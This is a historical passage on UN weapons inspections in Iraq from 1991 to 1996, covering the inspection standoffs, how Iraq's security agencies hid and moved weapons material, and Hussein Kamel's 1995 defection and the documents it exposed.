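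He also objected to the collection of names and private details. He wrote that inspectors had demanded information about employees' families, opened their bags and personal letters, searched the pockets of laboratory coats and photographed the number plates of their cars. He said this endangered the staff and amounted to a campaign of terror against them. The inspectors did collect names, since Kay told reporters that the papers identified senior personnel. They had grounds to do so, because Iraq had agreed in May to let them copy any record, and an investigation of a secret programme has to establish who worked on it. Hussein said the inspectors had also handled an employee's family photographs, and those grounds do not explain why they would need them.

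Hussein's most serious allegation was that the team had brought some of the documents with it. He argued that the only explanation for the inspectors searching before the responsible scientists arrived was that they wanted to plant papers, especially on 23 September. Iraq would recognise only the documents whose numbers its own team leader had sent Kay that day and those in the inventory of 30 September. Iraq soon undermined the allegation by admitting to weapons work. The dispute does show how the inventory helped both sides, by giving Iraq a record of what had left the building and making it harder for Iraq to disown those papers afterwards.

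The letter also accused one inspector of undressing in front of families in nearby flats. Gallucci called the complaint "beyond outrageous". He said the team's medical officer had wanted people to wash because the temperature was still above 38°C and the conditions were unsanitary. The inspectors had lined up and sprayed one another with water that was unfit to drink.

Ekeus thought the surprise visits themselves had shocked Iraq most, because Iraqi officials had never expected inspectors to go anywhere without telling them. Kay did not lead another inspection. Blix told him after the "parking lot mission", as Kay called it, that it was his last, and Kay left the IAEA early in 1992. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had left partly because the accusations of spying made it impossible for him to return to Baghdad.

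### July 1992: the Agriculture Ministry

On 5 July 1992 UNSCOM asked to inspect the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad without notice. Tucker writes that an intelligence tip had indicated that documents on Iraq's ballistic missiles were there. Such documents could have been especially valuable then, because they might have let UNSCOM check Iraq's undocumented account of the secret destruction of July 1991.

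Iraq refused to let the inspectors in, and later organised hostile street demonstrations against them. It accused two American team leaders, army major Karen Jansen and Mark Silver, of being CIA agents sent to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Harassment of inspectors was common in these years. Kay described threatening phone calls at night, obscene notes under hotel doors, slashed tyres and assaults by supposedly outraged civilians.

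The standoff lasted 17 days by Tucker's count and ended only after the Security Council threatened military action. Tucker says Iraq then allowed "a full inspection", but the Los Angeles Times reports that this was on condition that nobody from a country that had fought in the Gulf War took part. Ekeus agreed to send Germans, Swiss, Swedes and Finns, led by a German, Achim Biermann. The two accounts are compatible if Tucker meant that the team could search the whole building.

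Iraq had been asking for such a restriction for a year. It had complained about inspectors from hostile countries when Ekeus and Blix visited Baghdad in July 1991, and Hussein had counted the 27 Americans in his October letter. Members of the US Congress and some officials in the Bush administration criticised Ekeus for giving way. He insisted that Americans would take part in later inspections, and the concession did get a team inside. But it also let Iraq influence which inspectors could enter a site, after it had agreed in 1991 that UNSCOM could inspect wherever it chose.

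Neither Tucker nor the Los Angeles Times reports that the search turned up any missile documents. By then Iraq had had more than two weeks to remove them. The inspectors could photograph people leaving the building, but the powers Iraq had accepted in May 1991 did not let them search anyone's clothes. The September team had shown how much paper a few dozen people could hide in their clothes, and Gallucci had got documents out of a car park full of Iraqi officials who wanted them back. A few unarmed inspectors in the street had little chance of keeping every document inside the ministry, and they could not stop anyone from burning files indoors. The 1992 wait was more than twenty times as long as an 18-hour delay at another ministry in 1996, after which UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, conceded that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed.

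### A standoff after a search and a standoff before one

Iraq backed down both times under the threat of force, but the delay worked against the inspectors only in 1992. In 1991 they already had the papers when the guards closed the car park. While pressure on Iraq grew, they could photograph the documents and describe them to people abroad, so taking the papers back became less useful to Iraq each day. In 1992 the inspectors did not yet know whether the ministry held any papers, and each day after 5 July gave Iraq more time to remove them before the Council's threat opened the building.

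The delay also made the result of the search hard to interpret. Inspectors who find no missile files in an unannounced search have some reason to doubt the source of the tip. After 17 days, the tip may have been wrong or Iraq may have moved the files during the wait, so UNSCOM could not tell whether to trust the same source again. The refusal also did not prove that Iraq was hiding missile papers, because a government that believed the inspectors were American spies might have kept them out of any ministry.

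On the evening of 23 September, the inspectors already held the first set of documents but still lost part of it, because Iraqi officials could take it from them quickly and with few people watching. They kept the second set because it was under their clothes and the siege was on television. They had reached both sets by getting into the buildings before Iraq knew where they were going. At the Agriculture Ministry, Iraq stopped them at the entrance, so it never had to take papers from anyone in front of the cameras.

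## 1991–1995: the security units that hid and moved material

The standoff at the Agriculture Ministry nearly led to a military strike, and Iraq did not provoke another major standoff until March 1996, according to Tucker. He thinks Iraq wanted to improve its image so that the Security Council would lift the embargo. Clearing a site before the inspectors arrived was less risky than blocking the entrance, because it gave the inspectors nothing to film and left no refusal for the Council to condemn. But it required early warning, lorries, drivers who would keep quiet and somewhere to put the cargo, all of which Saddam's own security agencies could provide.

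### Who gave the orders and who drove the lorries

Much of the hidden equipment and paper belonged to the Military Industrialization Commission, the ministry that ran Iraq's arms factories. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, was its minister from 1991. He also knew the Special Security Organization (SSO), the agency best placed to hide things. According to the Iraq Survey Group's account of Iraq's security services, he had led it from about 1983 to 1989. The SSO existed to protect Saddam and eventually had more than 5,500 staff.

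Saddam's younger son, Qusay Hussein, ran the SSO during the Gulf War, although he was nominally deputy to its director. He became director himself in late 1991 or early 1992. He was about 24, with a law degree and no military rank, and he turned to Kamel for guidance. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the two men jointly directed the deception of the UN until 1995.

The Special Republican Guard (SRG) did most of the physical work. It normally guarded the grounds of the palaces and other sensitive places. Numerous sources told the Iraq Survey Group that between 1991 and 1995 the SSO directed the trucking of material from the military industry to SRG facilities for storage. These were good hiding places because the SRG did protect the president, so Iraq could object to a search of an SRG base on partly genuine security grounds, whatever was inside.

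Orders to the SRG formally came from the Republican Guard Secretariat, a headquarters office. The SSO sometimes tried to borrow SRG vehicles directly, but the SRG's commander would not release even one without a written order from the Secretariat. The SSO's Republican Guard security directorate also placed its own officers in Guard units down to battalion level. They bypassed the army's chain of command and reported to the directorate's head, who could contact Qusay directly.

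This network could have passed on orders to hide material and checked that units obeyed them. That is an inference, because the Iraq Survey Group describes the officers' job as watching for disloyalty and security breaches. Its description also focuses on the agencies shortly before the 2003 invasion, and the arrangements may have differed in 1991.

The factories had to prepare the material for removal. According to UNSCOM's final report, of January 1999, the nuclear weapons plant at Al Atheer, for example, received instructions in April 1991 to remove evidence, send documents to hiding places, alter its buildings, invent cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections.

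A later document shows a factory still doing this in 1993. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had replaced Ekeus as UNSCOM's chairman, described it to the Security Council in June 1998 (Butler, 1998, *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council*, an unofficial text). The document records a meeting on 20 February 1993 at a factory that had made missile launchers. Its managers undertook to move documents relevant to UNSCOM's work to "alternative sites" and destroy the "soiled" ones, but to keep the commercial files. Iraq had claimed that all such factories handed over their papers for destruction by October 1991. The commercial files mattered to UNSCOM because contracts showed what Iraq had imported.

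Two other bodies dealt with the outside world. The Mukhabarat, Iraq's general intelligence service, had used front companies abroad to buy weapons parts in the 1980s, and UNSCOM found evidence in 1995 that it was still doing so. The National Monitoring Directorate worked openly with the inspectors and supplied the minders, who could also slow inspections. The minders stopped plant workers from answering questions, and officials who spoke fluent English at other times claimed to need an interpreter. At Salman Pak, a biological research site, Iraqi soldiers put live munitions and a radioactive source in bunkers that a team was about to inspect. The team had to wait for someone to remove the munitions and for a nuclear expert to check the source.

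Iraq may later have made this division of labour more formal. Pike's *Special Security Committee* cites a November 1997 report about a committee created in 1996, with Qusay as deputy chairman and a staff of about 2,000. According to the report, half the staff handled the inspectors and the other half hid and moved material. These figures come from a single report and should not be applied to 1991.

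### How much UNSCOM knew about the chain of command

The Iraq Survey Group could question the officials themselves, but it warned that they often played down their own part and blamed people who were dead or had fled. Kamel and Qusay were both dead by then, so other officials could safely name them as the organisers. The group checked some of this testimony against captured documents.

UNSCOM had reached a similar view earlier from different evidence. Overhead pictures from 1991 showed SRG vehicles moving nuclear equipment that Iraq was hiding from the IAEA, and some of the men involved belonged to the SRG. The evidence about the SSO was weaker, and UNSCOM wrote only that it "assessed" that a more senior body gave the overall direction and that this body "appeared" to be the SSO.

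Accounts of who oversaw the SSO also differ. Iraq had admitted to a High Level Committee under Tariq Aziz in the summer of 1991. By January 1999 several informants had told UNSCOM about a small committee, chaired by Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, that controlled a unit for moving and guarding hidden items. Qusay reported to the secretary until 2001, so the informants may have been describing a higher level of the same organisation. They may also have been describing a later organisation.

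Iraq denied that any such organisation existed. In 1997 Aziz dismissed the hiding as "limited operations of no practical value" by Kamel and a few others in 1991, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998) repeated this version to the Security Council and called UNSCOM's view a "concealment theory". By June 1998 Iraq had admitted that the SRG played a minor supporting role in 1991, but it still denied that the SSO was involved in the secret destruction of weapons in July 1991.

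Kamel may have started some of this on his own authority. He had overseen both the SRG and the military industry in the 1980s, and few people would have dared to refuse him. But he could hardly have kept using the president's guards and their bases for four years without Qusay or Saddam finding out. The 1993 factory document also contradicts the claim that the hiding was confined to 1991.

### How Iraq got warning

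The SSO and SRG needed to know where the inspectors were going, ideally by the night before. Tucker reports that Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to UN radio frequencies. Tucker attributes this surveillance to the Iraqi intelligence services in general, but UNSCOM's later informants said the SSO played a key part in tracking the inspectors.

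Iraq also placed spies on the staff of UNSCOM's Baghdad office. The best-known case came to light in August 1995, when Kamel defected to Jordan and Ekeus went to Amman to meet him. According to an account in *Der Spiegel* that Tucker retells, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as an agent he had planted in UNSCOM, and angrily refused to talk in front of him. Iraq could learn far more from an interpreter than from a microphone in a hotel room, because officials had to speak freely in front of him to do their work. The account also suggests that Kamel, the minister whose factories had the most to hide, was running at least one of the spies himself.

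Iraq could learn much about inspections without spying. Each new team told the National Monitoring Directorate its purpose on arrival, and the team's expertise was a further clue, since missile engineers were unlikely to be looking for anthrax. UNSCOM had no resident missile inspectors in Baghdad until August 1994, so before then Iraq could see when missile teams arrived and left. UNSCOM's final report says that Iraq worked hard to predict inspections and seemed to have identified "blocks of time" and certain places in which they would occur. Iraq could then do forbidden work between these periods with little fear of a visit.

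For distant sites, Iraq demanded 15 hours' notice of helicopter flights. The safety reason it gave had some basis, because coalition aircraft were patrolling no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq and Iraqi gunners had reason to be nervous about anything in the air. Iraq also threatened a few times to shoot at UN helicopters that approached presidential palaces or other secure areas. But the notice rule meant that teams could achieve real surprise only at sites they could reach by road from Baghdad.

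Fifteen hours' notice protected only what the SRG could move. A crew could remove files, tools or a missile on its trailer in that time, but not a chemical plant with its pipes and contaminated soil.

### What UNSCOM did about it

UNSCOM was slow to respond, even after teams found sites that Iraqis had clearly cleaned just before they arrived. Tucker blames the UN's culture, which encouraged staff to share information openly, although many inspectors had military or intelligence backgrounds and understood the danger of doing so.

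UNSCOM eventually took what Tucker calls modest steps to protect its information. It set up secure rooms in Baghdad and New York, marked its reports "UNSCOM-Sensitive", restricted who could read them, and allowed only chief inspectors to speak to journalists. Inspectors used call signs on the radio so that eavesdroppers could not identify them. The UN agencies also stopped telling Iraq everything they knew, because Iraqi officials had been using the inspectors' questions to work out what they could still safely leave out of a declaration.

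The secure rooms and restricted reports were probably the most useful, because they protected the choice of target before a team set out. Call signs hid the speaker's name, but not the destination if someone mentioned it over the radio. None of these measures would have stopped a spy whose job required him to be in the room. They also did nothing about the 15 hours. In January 1999, after the inspections had ended, UNSCOM proposed permanent bases in Mosul and Basra, from which inspectors could have reached nearly all of its listed sites within two hours. The bases would have required more resident staff.

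### Major Izzadin's villa

Butler presented a small-scale example of the system in June 1998. In July 1991, superiors ordered Izzadin al-Majid, a major in the SRG, to take in a shipment and hide it at his villa in Abu Ghraib, a western suburb of Baghdad. The shipment contained production tools and critical components from Project 1728, Iraq's programme to build its own engines for Scuds, the Soviet-designed missiles on which its long-range force depended. Iraq was supposedly destroying this equipment in secret at the time, but someone had diverted part of it.

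The load stayed at the villa until March 1992, when the SRG moved it elsewhere. That month Iraq first told UNSCOM about the secret destruction and said that nothing was left.

The inspectors never saw the tools at the villa. According to UNSCOM's final report, they learned about the tools later from Izzadin and other participants, and then asked Iraq. Iraq confirmed the diversion but said that Kamel had ordered it, and claimed that it had later destroyed the equipment. The diversion is therefore well established, but who ordered it is much less certain, because Iraq was by then blaming Kamel for nearly everything.

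Inspectors working from lists of factories and barracks were unlikely to search a private house. They had the legal right to enter it, but they would have needed a reason to pick that villa from all the others in Baghdad. Anyone who knew about the shipment could have given them one, so limiting the number of people who knew reduced the risk of discovery. Izzadin shared a family name with Kamel, so Iraq may have been relying on relatives as well as soldiers to keep the secret.

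### Ten truckloads or a hundred vehicles: Al Alam

To explain the villa, Iraq told UNSCOM that in July 1991 it had sent ten semi-trailers of engine components to the Tikrit area, north of Baghdad, and hidden them there for about a week. It said it had then blown up and buried the contents of nine at Al Alam, a dry riverbed near the town, and that the tenth had gone to Izzadin.

UNSCOM checked this against overhead pictures. According to the text published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they showed more than 100 vehicles at Al Alam between 1 and 7 July. Vehicles remained there until 18 July, and analysts saw no sign of destruction until 22 July, after the vehicles had dispersed. Iraq denied any such operation but did not explain the other 90 or so vehicles. UNSCOM's own U-2 flights did not begin until September 1991, so the pictures must have come from a government.

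The debris did not match Iraq's account either. Iraq had declared that it destroyed an estimated 100 tonnes of material at Al Alam, but UNSCOM could account for only 12. Late in 1997 Iraq said that in April or May 1992 it had secretly dug up the assembled components and melted them down. UNSCOM then looked for the metal from this and four other meltings. It could verify about 50 tonnes out of 200, and Iraq said it had thrown some of the rest into rivers and canals. In July 1998 Iraq admitted that it had misled UNSCOM for two years about how it destroyed its engine components.

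Butler presented the vehicles as evidence that Iraq might have diverted far more than one trailer-load. The pictures support part of this argument, because they showed roughly how many vehicles were there and when, and contradicted Iraq's timetable. They did not show what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying. By Iraq's own figures, it did not need so many vehicles, since 100 tonnes spread over nine semi-trailers is about 11 tonnes each, an ordinary load. The extra vehicles probably had another purpose, which may not have involved missiles.

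The vehicles at Al Alam may have been connected with the nuclear equipment. Butler reminded the Council that they had gathered in the week after inspectors photographed the calutron convoy of more than 85 vehicles leaving Fallujah, but he did not claim that they were the same vehicles. If some of them were, the gathering would be evidence of Iraq's panic over its nuclear programme and would reveal little about missing missile parts. UNSCOM could not rule this out without records of who had sent the vehicles and what they carried.

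### Convoys without papers

A movement of more than 100 vehicles should have left traces in the logs of Iraq's many checkpoints or in the files of local offices. UNSCOM inspectors searched government and security offices in the Tikrit region and found no documents about it. UNSCOM also asked for checkpoint records and vehicle logs, and Iraq replied that none were available.

The investigation revealed that convoys under SSO control could pass through the checkpoints without documents. A soldier at a roadblock had little reason to challenge the agency that protected Saddam. The SSO also ranked above the other security services, which reported threats against the regime to it but did not learn about its operations. In the period the Iraq Survey Group describes, the SSO had its own battalion-sized unit, some of it in police cars, to secure important roads around Baghdad and Tikrit.

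This exemption prevented investigators from tracing hidden material back through records of its movement. A normal shipment leaves a record at the factory, at each checkpoint and at the warehouse, and someone who destroys one record may forget the others. An SSO convoy left no record at the checkpoints, and a villa or a guards' barracks had no reason to keep a warehouse ledger. Only the people who had organised or worked on the shipment could say where it had gone.

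UNSCOM took the missing paperwork at Al Alam as a sign that the SSO had sent the vehicles, because an ordinary army convoy would have had papers. This reasoning holds only if the logs never existed. If Iraqi officials burned or removed them before the search, any part of the army might have sent the vehicles.

Some written record of the SRG's part may still have existed. If its commander insisted in 1991 on a written order before releasing a vehicle, the Republican Guard Secretariat must have issued orders for at least some of the convoys. By June 1998 UNSCOM had repeatedly asked Iraq for similar records, the SRG orders that assigned named people to concealment work, and Iraq had replied that no such orders existed.

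### Why surprise visits stopped producing finds

The first no-notice inspections uncovered a great deal about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes. Tucker writes that after 1992, teams repeatedly found nothing at sites where friendly intelligence agencies expected Scuds, chemical or biological weapons, or nuclear material. He names Iraq's improved counterintelligence as one reason. Iraq may also have had few such weapons left by then.

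A simple calculation shows why UNSCOM had trouble telling these explanations apart:

chance of a find = chance that the tip is right × chance that the item is still there when the team arrives

If half of all tips were right but Iraq cleared four out of five of those sites in time, inspectors would find something on one visit in ten (0.5 × 0.2). They would find something equally often if Iraq never got any warning but only one tip in ten was right. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from the number of finds alone whether they need better security or better tips.

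There is good evidence that Iraq had advance warning of some inspections. Tucker reports that Iraqi surveillance and infiltration gave away the targets of several inspections, and that teams arrived to find sites painstakingly cleaned. Iraq was also still hiding things a successful surprise visit could have found. In 1993 and 1994 it secretly tested missiles and tried to copy Scud gyroscopes, the instruments that keep a missile on course, partly in factories that UNSCOM was already monitoring.

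Iraq had also kept equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. In August 1997 it admitted to some 200 undeclared pieces, which it said had been in 20 shipping containers at Taji, near Baghdad, since 1991. Overhead pictures showed no such containers there in 1994 but 20 by mid-1995. An inspector who raided the right building at Taji in 1994 would have found nothing, because the equipment was presumably somewhere else.

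The other explanation rests on what investigators learned after 2003. *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that by the mid-1990s Iraq was essentially free of militarily significant stocks of banned weapons. If so, most of the tips about hidden missiles and chemical shells were wrong or out of date, and perfect secrecy would not have improved the results much. This explanation better fits one search that Tucker describes. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had buried biological munitions in a field near Salman Pak. Muslim clergymen pleaded for two hours that it was a graveyard, but the team dug there over several days and found nothing incriminating. Iraq could not have dug up a field of munitions in those two hours while the inspectors watched. It might have emptied the field before they came, but the tip may also have been wrong.

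Bad tips and leaks probably each explain some of the failed inspections. When inspectors looked for complete weapons and found nothing, the weapons most likely no longer existed. Documents, tools and components did exist, and Iraq's advance warnings and lorries helped keep them from the inspectors. The intelligence agencies mostly sent inspectors after weapons, so bad tips may account for more of the failures than leaks do.

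UNSCOM could not have worked this out at the time, because a freshly cleaned room looked like proof that Iraq had just removed something important. Sometimes Iraq may only have removed something that embarrassed the security services. The SSO, for example, ran a laboratory that tested Saddam's food and clothing for poison. Iraq had declared that it belonged to the Ministry of Trade, and Qusay planned to deny the SSO's ownership even if inspectors confronted him. The inspectors who visited knew what the laboratory did, but believed it belonged to the ministry.

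## August 1995: the defection and documents that exposed four years of hiding

Surprise visits were finding little, but UNSCOM made progress by checking import figures. Until the summer of 1995, Iraq maintained that its biological programme consisted of ten people doing research, and inspectors had never found a biological weapon to contradict this. The best evidence against Iraq's claim was the missing growth medium, the nutrient mixture that laboratories use to cultivate bacteria.

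### 39 tons of growth medium

UNSCOM's calculation, which the United Nations published in April 1995, began with the nearly 39,000 kilograms of medium that an Iraqi import agency bought in 1988. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year:

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years of hospital use

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years, so hospitals could have used about one ton before the rest expired. Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage. The missing 17 tons would have supplied the hospitals for 85 years. The largest drums each held half a year's supply for the whole country, even though medium spoils quickly after opening.

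Iraq said that the agency had bought the medium for the Ministry of Health and had made a one-off mistake about quantity and packaging. It blamed the loss of the other 17 tons on the post-war riots, which it said had also destroyed the paperwork. A buying error and a riot are both plausible, but other facts counted against this story:

- Iraq said it had sent no medium to regions that had no riots, such as Baghdad.
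- It did not resupply the hospitals that had supposedly lost their stock, although it still had plenty in good condition.
- The agency had not bought the types that hospitals use most. The types it had bought were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.
- The Ministry of Health kept buying medium in small quantities through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the agency had bought 2¼ tons of them.
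- UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, so 1988 was not a one-off.
- Iraq produced papers to prove the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

These facts made the hospital story untenable, but they did not show how much anthrax or toxin Iraq had made, or where. One clue to the location was that the plant at Al Hakam, which Iraq called an animal-feed factory, had expensive air filters of a kind needed for work with dangerous germs.

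### The July admission

Iraq also tried to bargain. In the spring of 1995 it said it could resolve the biological questions, but only after UNSCOM agreed that all the other investigations were finished, according to the United Nations (1995). UNSCOM's report of 20 June partly met that condition. According to the summary in *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM believed that it broadly understood the missile and chemical programmes and that the remaining uncertainties did not fit a pattern of concealment.

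On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it denied putting either into weapons.

Butler later told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted this only because UNSCOM confronted it with the growth-medium evidence. That evidence explains why Iraq abandoned its story about the ten researchers, but the bargaining better explains the timing. Iraq had known about the figures for months and confessed only after it judged the June report favourable enough.

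UNSCOM had published the total, so Iraq also knew what the figures in its next account had to add up to. UNSCOM strongly suspected that, in a declaration drafted in July, Iraq adjusted the amounts of agent it reported producing to account for the missing medium.

Iraq submitted the formal version on 4 August, still denying that it had made biological weapons. It had also threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council made progress towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

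### Kamel's flight to Jordan

On the night of 7 August, Hussein Kamel, who had run the arms industry and helped direct the concealment, drove to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were both Saddam's daughters. Woods, Palkki and Stout quote a Republican Guard commander who heard "screaming, cursing, and insults" when Saddam telephoned him the next day. In *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview for Time magazine, Fischer reports that Kamel said he had acted in his country's interests. Kamel denied that he had met the CIA, but Fischer's sources said he had.

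The Iraqi government could not know what Kamel would reveal, so it hurried to make its own disclosures first. On 13 August the oil minister, General Amer Rashid, sent Ekeus a letter inviting him to Baghdad. Rashid wrote that Kamel had ordered technicians to hide information from the inspectors and to keep the order secret from Tariq Aziz and him. The next day Aziz withdrew the 31 August deadline. Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times (2003) about an "almost hysterical" plea to visit Baghdad before he went to Amman.

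He went to Baghdad first. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its declaration, less than two weeks old, and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. UNSCOM's October report, also published by the United Nations, gives Iraq's breakdown:

| Agent | Effect | Bombs | Missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | Paralysis | 100 | 13 |
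| Anthrax | Fatal infection | 50 | 10 |
| Aflatoxin | Liver cancer | 16 | 2 |

Iraq said it had kept these weapons at four sites throughout the war. UNSCOM warned that it had not verified any of this.

### 20 August: the chicken farm

As Ekeus prepared to leave Baghdad on 20 August, he complained publicly that Iraq had handed over no documents to support its new account. Rashid then asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus and his team found wooden and metal boxes of papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes, photographs and some banned components.

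Descriptions of the material vary. UNSCOM counted well over half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme. Cockburn, reporting from Amman for The Independent, wrote of 147 boxes, close to UNSCOM's later figure of 150, but said they all contained documents on germ warfare. Tucker puts the whole release at 40 tons. Half a million ordinary sheets weigh only about 2.5 tonnes, so if his figure is right, most of the weight was probably equipment.

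The papers soon exposed another false declaration. In March 1995 Iraq had said that it made the nerve agent VX only on a laboratory scale, between April 1987 and September 1988, and then gave up because the product was poor. UNSCOM's chemists found evidence of a much larger programme in the boxes and confronted Iraqi officials with it. UNSCOM concluded that the programme had run from May 1985 to December 1990 and had produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, a chemical it used only for VX, in 1990. That was enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent. By November Iraq had raised its declared VX production from 260 kilograms to 3.3 tonnes, according to UNSCOM's December report.

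Iraqi officials now explained how the papers had survived. In the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites to pack their most important technical papers. Men from the special security organisations had collected the documents without written orders or receipts.

### Why UNSCOM thought Iraq had removed files

UNSCOM's main reason was that the collection had gaps. The boxes held papers from individual weapons sites but nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialization Commission or the Defence Ministry's archives. Butler said they also lacked the drawings needed to assemble a complete Scud, detailed recipes for chemical agents and any meaningful papers on turning germs into weapons. Iraqis had told UNSCOM about biological studies that did not appear in the documents.

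Aerial photographs added to the suspicion. On 26 July about ten shipping containers stood between two sheds at the farm. On 9 August, the day after Kamel reached Amman, the containers were gone, trucks were driving in and out, and boxes were stacked near where UNSCOM later found the papers. By 19 August the trucks had left too. Iraq said the containers had carried the annual potato harvest, but photographs from other years showed no such containers.

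The farm manager said that the SSO had detained him on 9 August. Iraq denied that the SSO was involved and said that security men from the arms industry had discovered the papers that day but forgotten to report them until 18 August. High-level defectors told UNSCOM that the material had been at several places around Baghdad, including officials' homes, when Kamel fled. Butler suggested that the SSO had gathered it at the farm and sorted it into papers to hand over and papers to keep, but he acknowledged that he could not prove this.

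The missing archives are better evidence than the missing containers. The photographs do not show what was in the containers. Butler said that the photograph from 19 August showed none at the farm, but UNSCOM's 1995 account mentions shipping containers of miscellaneous equipment there on 20 August. They may have been out of view or brought there overnight. The evidence from the archives does not depend on the photographs, since a large weapons programme would have produced orders and contracts at its headquarters as well as technical papers in its factories.

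### What the inspectors had missed

The biological weapons were the most alarming discovery, but Butler lists other things UNSCOM had missed, including a secret "crash" effort to produce a nuclear weapon and the centrifuge programme. Inspectors had identified a large centrifuge factory in July 1991, so he presumably meant that Iraq had hidden much of the centrifuge work.

Iraq had also concealed that it could make engines for Scud-type missiles. It had told UNSCOM in 1992 that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles, when the true number was 83. The false figures still added up, and UNSCOM thought the extra six covered undeclared tests and Iraq's attempts to build its own missiles.

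The figures in Iraq's new account of the engines were also consistent with each other. Iraq said it had made about 80 major engine assemblies, rejected 53, used 17 in tests and destroyed the other ten. UNSCOM had no evidence to confirm how many Iraq had made or what had happened to them.

Some of the hidden missile work took place long after the ceasefire. In 1993 and 1994 Iraq secretly tested anti-aircraft missiles that a project called G-1 had modified to hit targets on the ground, potentially beyond the 150-kilometre limit. In October 1995 Iraq handed over 18 hidden gyroscopes for banned missiles, without satisfactorily explaining the delay. It also admitted that one of its missile plants had received orders to start work on banned gyroscopes in late 1993.

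In November, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had been buying foreign guidance equipment, including gyroscopes. Jordan intercepted a large shipment of missile parts on its way to Iraq. Iraq denied trying to buy them but later acknowledged that some were already in the country. UNSCOM had evidence that they were for long-range missiles. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies text calls this the Gharbiah affair. On 16 November, Iraq had submitted a missile declaration of more than 2,500 pages and called it final, but it did not mention these purchases. Iraq could not blame that omission on Kamel, who had fled three months earlier.

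### What Kamel told the inspectors

Ekeus met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the meeting lasted about three hours, and Zifferero of the IAEA and N. Smidovich of UNSCOM also attended. The interpreter came from the Jordanian royal court, which fits the story that Kamel had refused to talk in front of UNSCOM's interpreter.

Kamel said Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) quotes him as saying, "I ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons." He said the biological weapons and missiles had also been destroyed, but that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making more missiles.

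UNSCOM's October report says only that the meeting produced useful information. UNSCOM had reasons not to accept Kamel's word. Aziz was also saying that Iraq had destroyed everything, and Kamel had helped run the deception that UNSCOM was only then uncovering. He was also unreliable on at least one point. He said Iraq had ended its VX programme after putting the agent into bombs late in the Iran–Iraq war, but UNSCOM concluded that it continued until December 1990. But Kamel had turned against the government, and his admission about the blueprints suggests that he was not simply trying to clear Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group's findings later supported the main part of his claim.

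American leaders used Kamel's defection selectively before the 2003 invasion. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed* recounts that President George W. Bush and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited Kamel in their case against Iraq. John Barry of Newsweek then obtained the transcript and reported that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone. UNSCOM could reasonably ask for proof of this claim, but politicians who used Kamel as a witness to Iraq's deception should have told the public he had made it.

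### Which methods worked

Surprise visits had exposed the calutrons and the nuclear papers in 1991, but they contributed little to the discoveries of 1995. Access to the right building was often not enough. Inspectors visited Al Hakam more than 20 times between April and October 1995, and UNSCOM had 16 cameras there, but neither the visits nor the cameras could show directly what the plant had made before the war. Cameras were more useful for monitoring known equipment, and that year they recorded Iraqi staff using missile-engine machinery that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using.

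Accounting based on supplier records led to the July admission. But it revealed less about engines that Iraq made itself, and it could not show whether a bacterial culture had gone into a bomb. It could also leave questions open for years. In 1998 UNSCOM still knew of undeclared yeast extract, an ingredient of growth medium, enough to produce three or four times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. Iraq said UNSCOM had confused the extract with orders for a forensic laboratory.

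Kamel's defection had the largest effect, but his testimony explains only part of it. Iraq admitted to its biological weapons five days before he met Ekeus and handed over the boxes two days before, in reaction to what he might say. Kamel had overseen all the weapons programmes, so Iraq had more to fear from him than from a defector who knew about only one factory. *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the American media-monitoring group FAIR, quotes UNSCOM's view in 1999 that its work divided into the periods before and after his departure.

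UNSCOM could not have planned for Kamel's defection. Tucker speculates that its detective work had increased tensions inside the regime and may have contributed to his decision. Without Kamel, UNSCOM would have faced the 31 August deadline soon after reporting that it largely understood the missile and chemical programmes. In its December report, UNSCOM estimated that uncovering the same information would otherwise have taken long periods of inspection and research into foreign purchases. It also concluded that senior officials had run an organised concealment system for four years without its noticing, and it decided to investigate that system directly.

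## 1996–1997: inspections aimed at the concealment system

After Hussein Kamel's defection, UNSCOM kept looking for weapons but also began looking for the people who had hidden them. In March 1996 it started sending teams to the barracks and offices of Iraq's security services. *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from the Washington Institute, an American think tank on Middle East policy, describes this as a shift in focus from suspected weapons sites to the mechanism that concealed what Iraq had kept.

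Weapons can move, so a tip about a missile on a trailer could be out of date before inspectors arrived. The unit that towed the trailer was easier to find, because it had a base, a commander, vehicles and a radio network. If inspectors could identify the unit and whoever gave it orders, they might find the missile wherever it was, or learn that the unit no longer had anything to protect.

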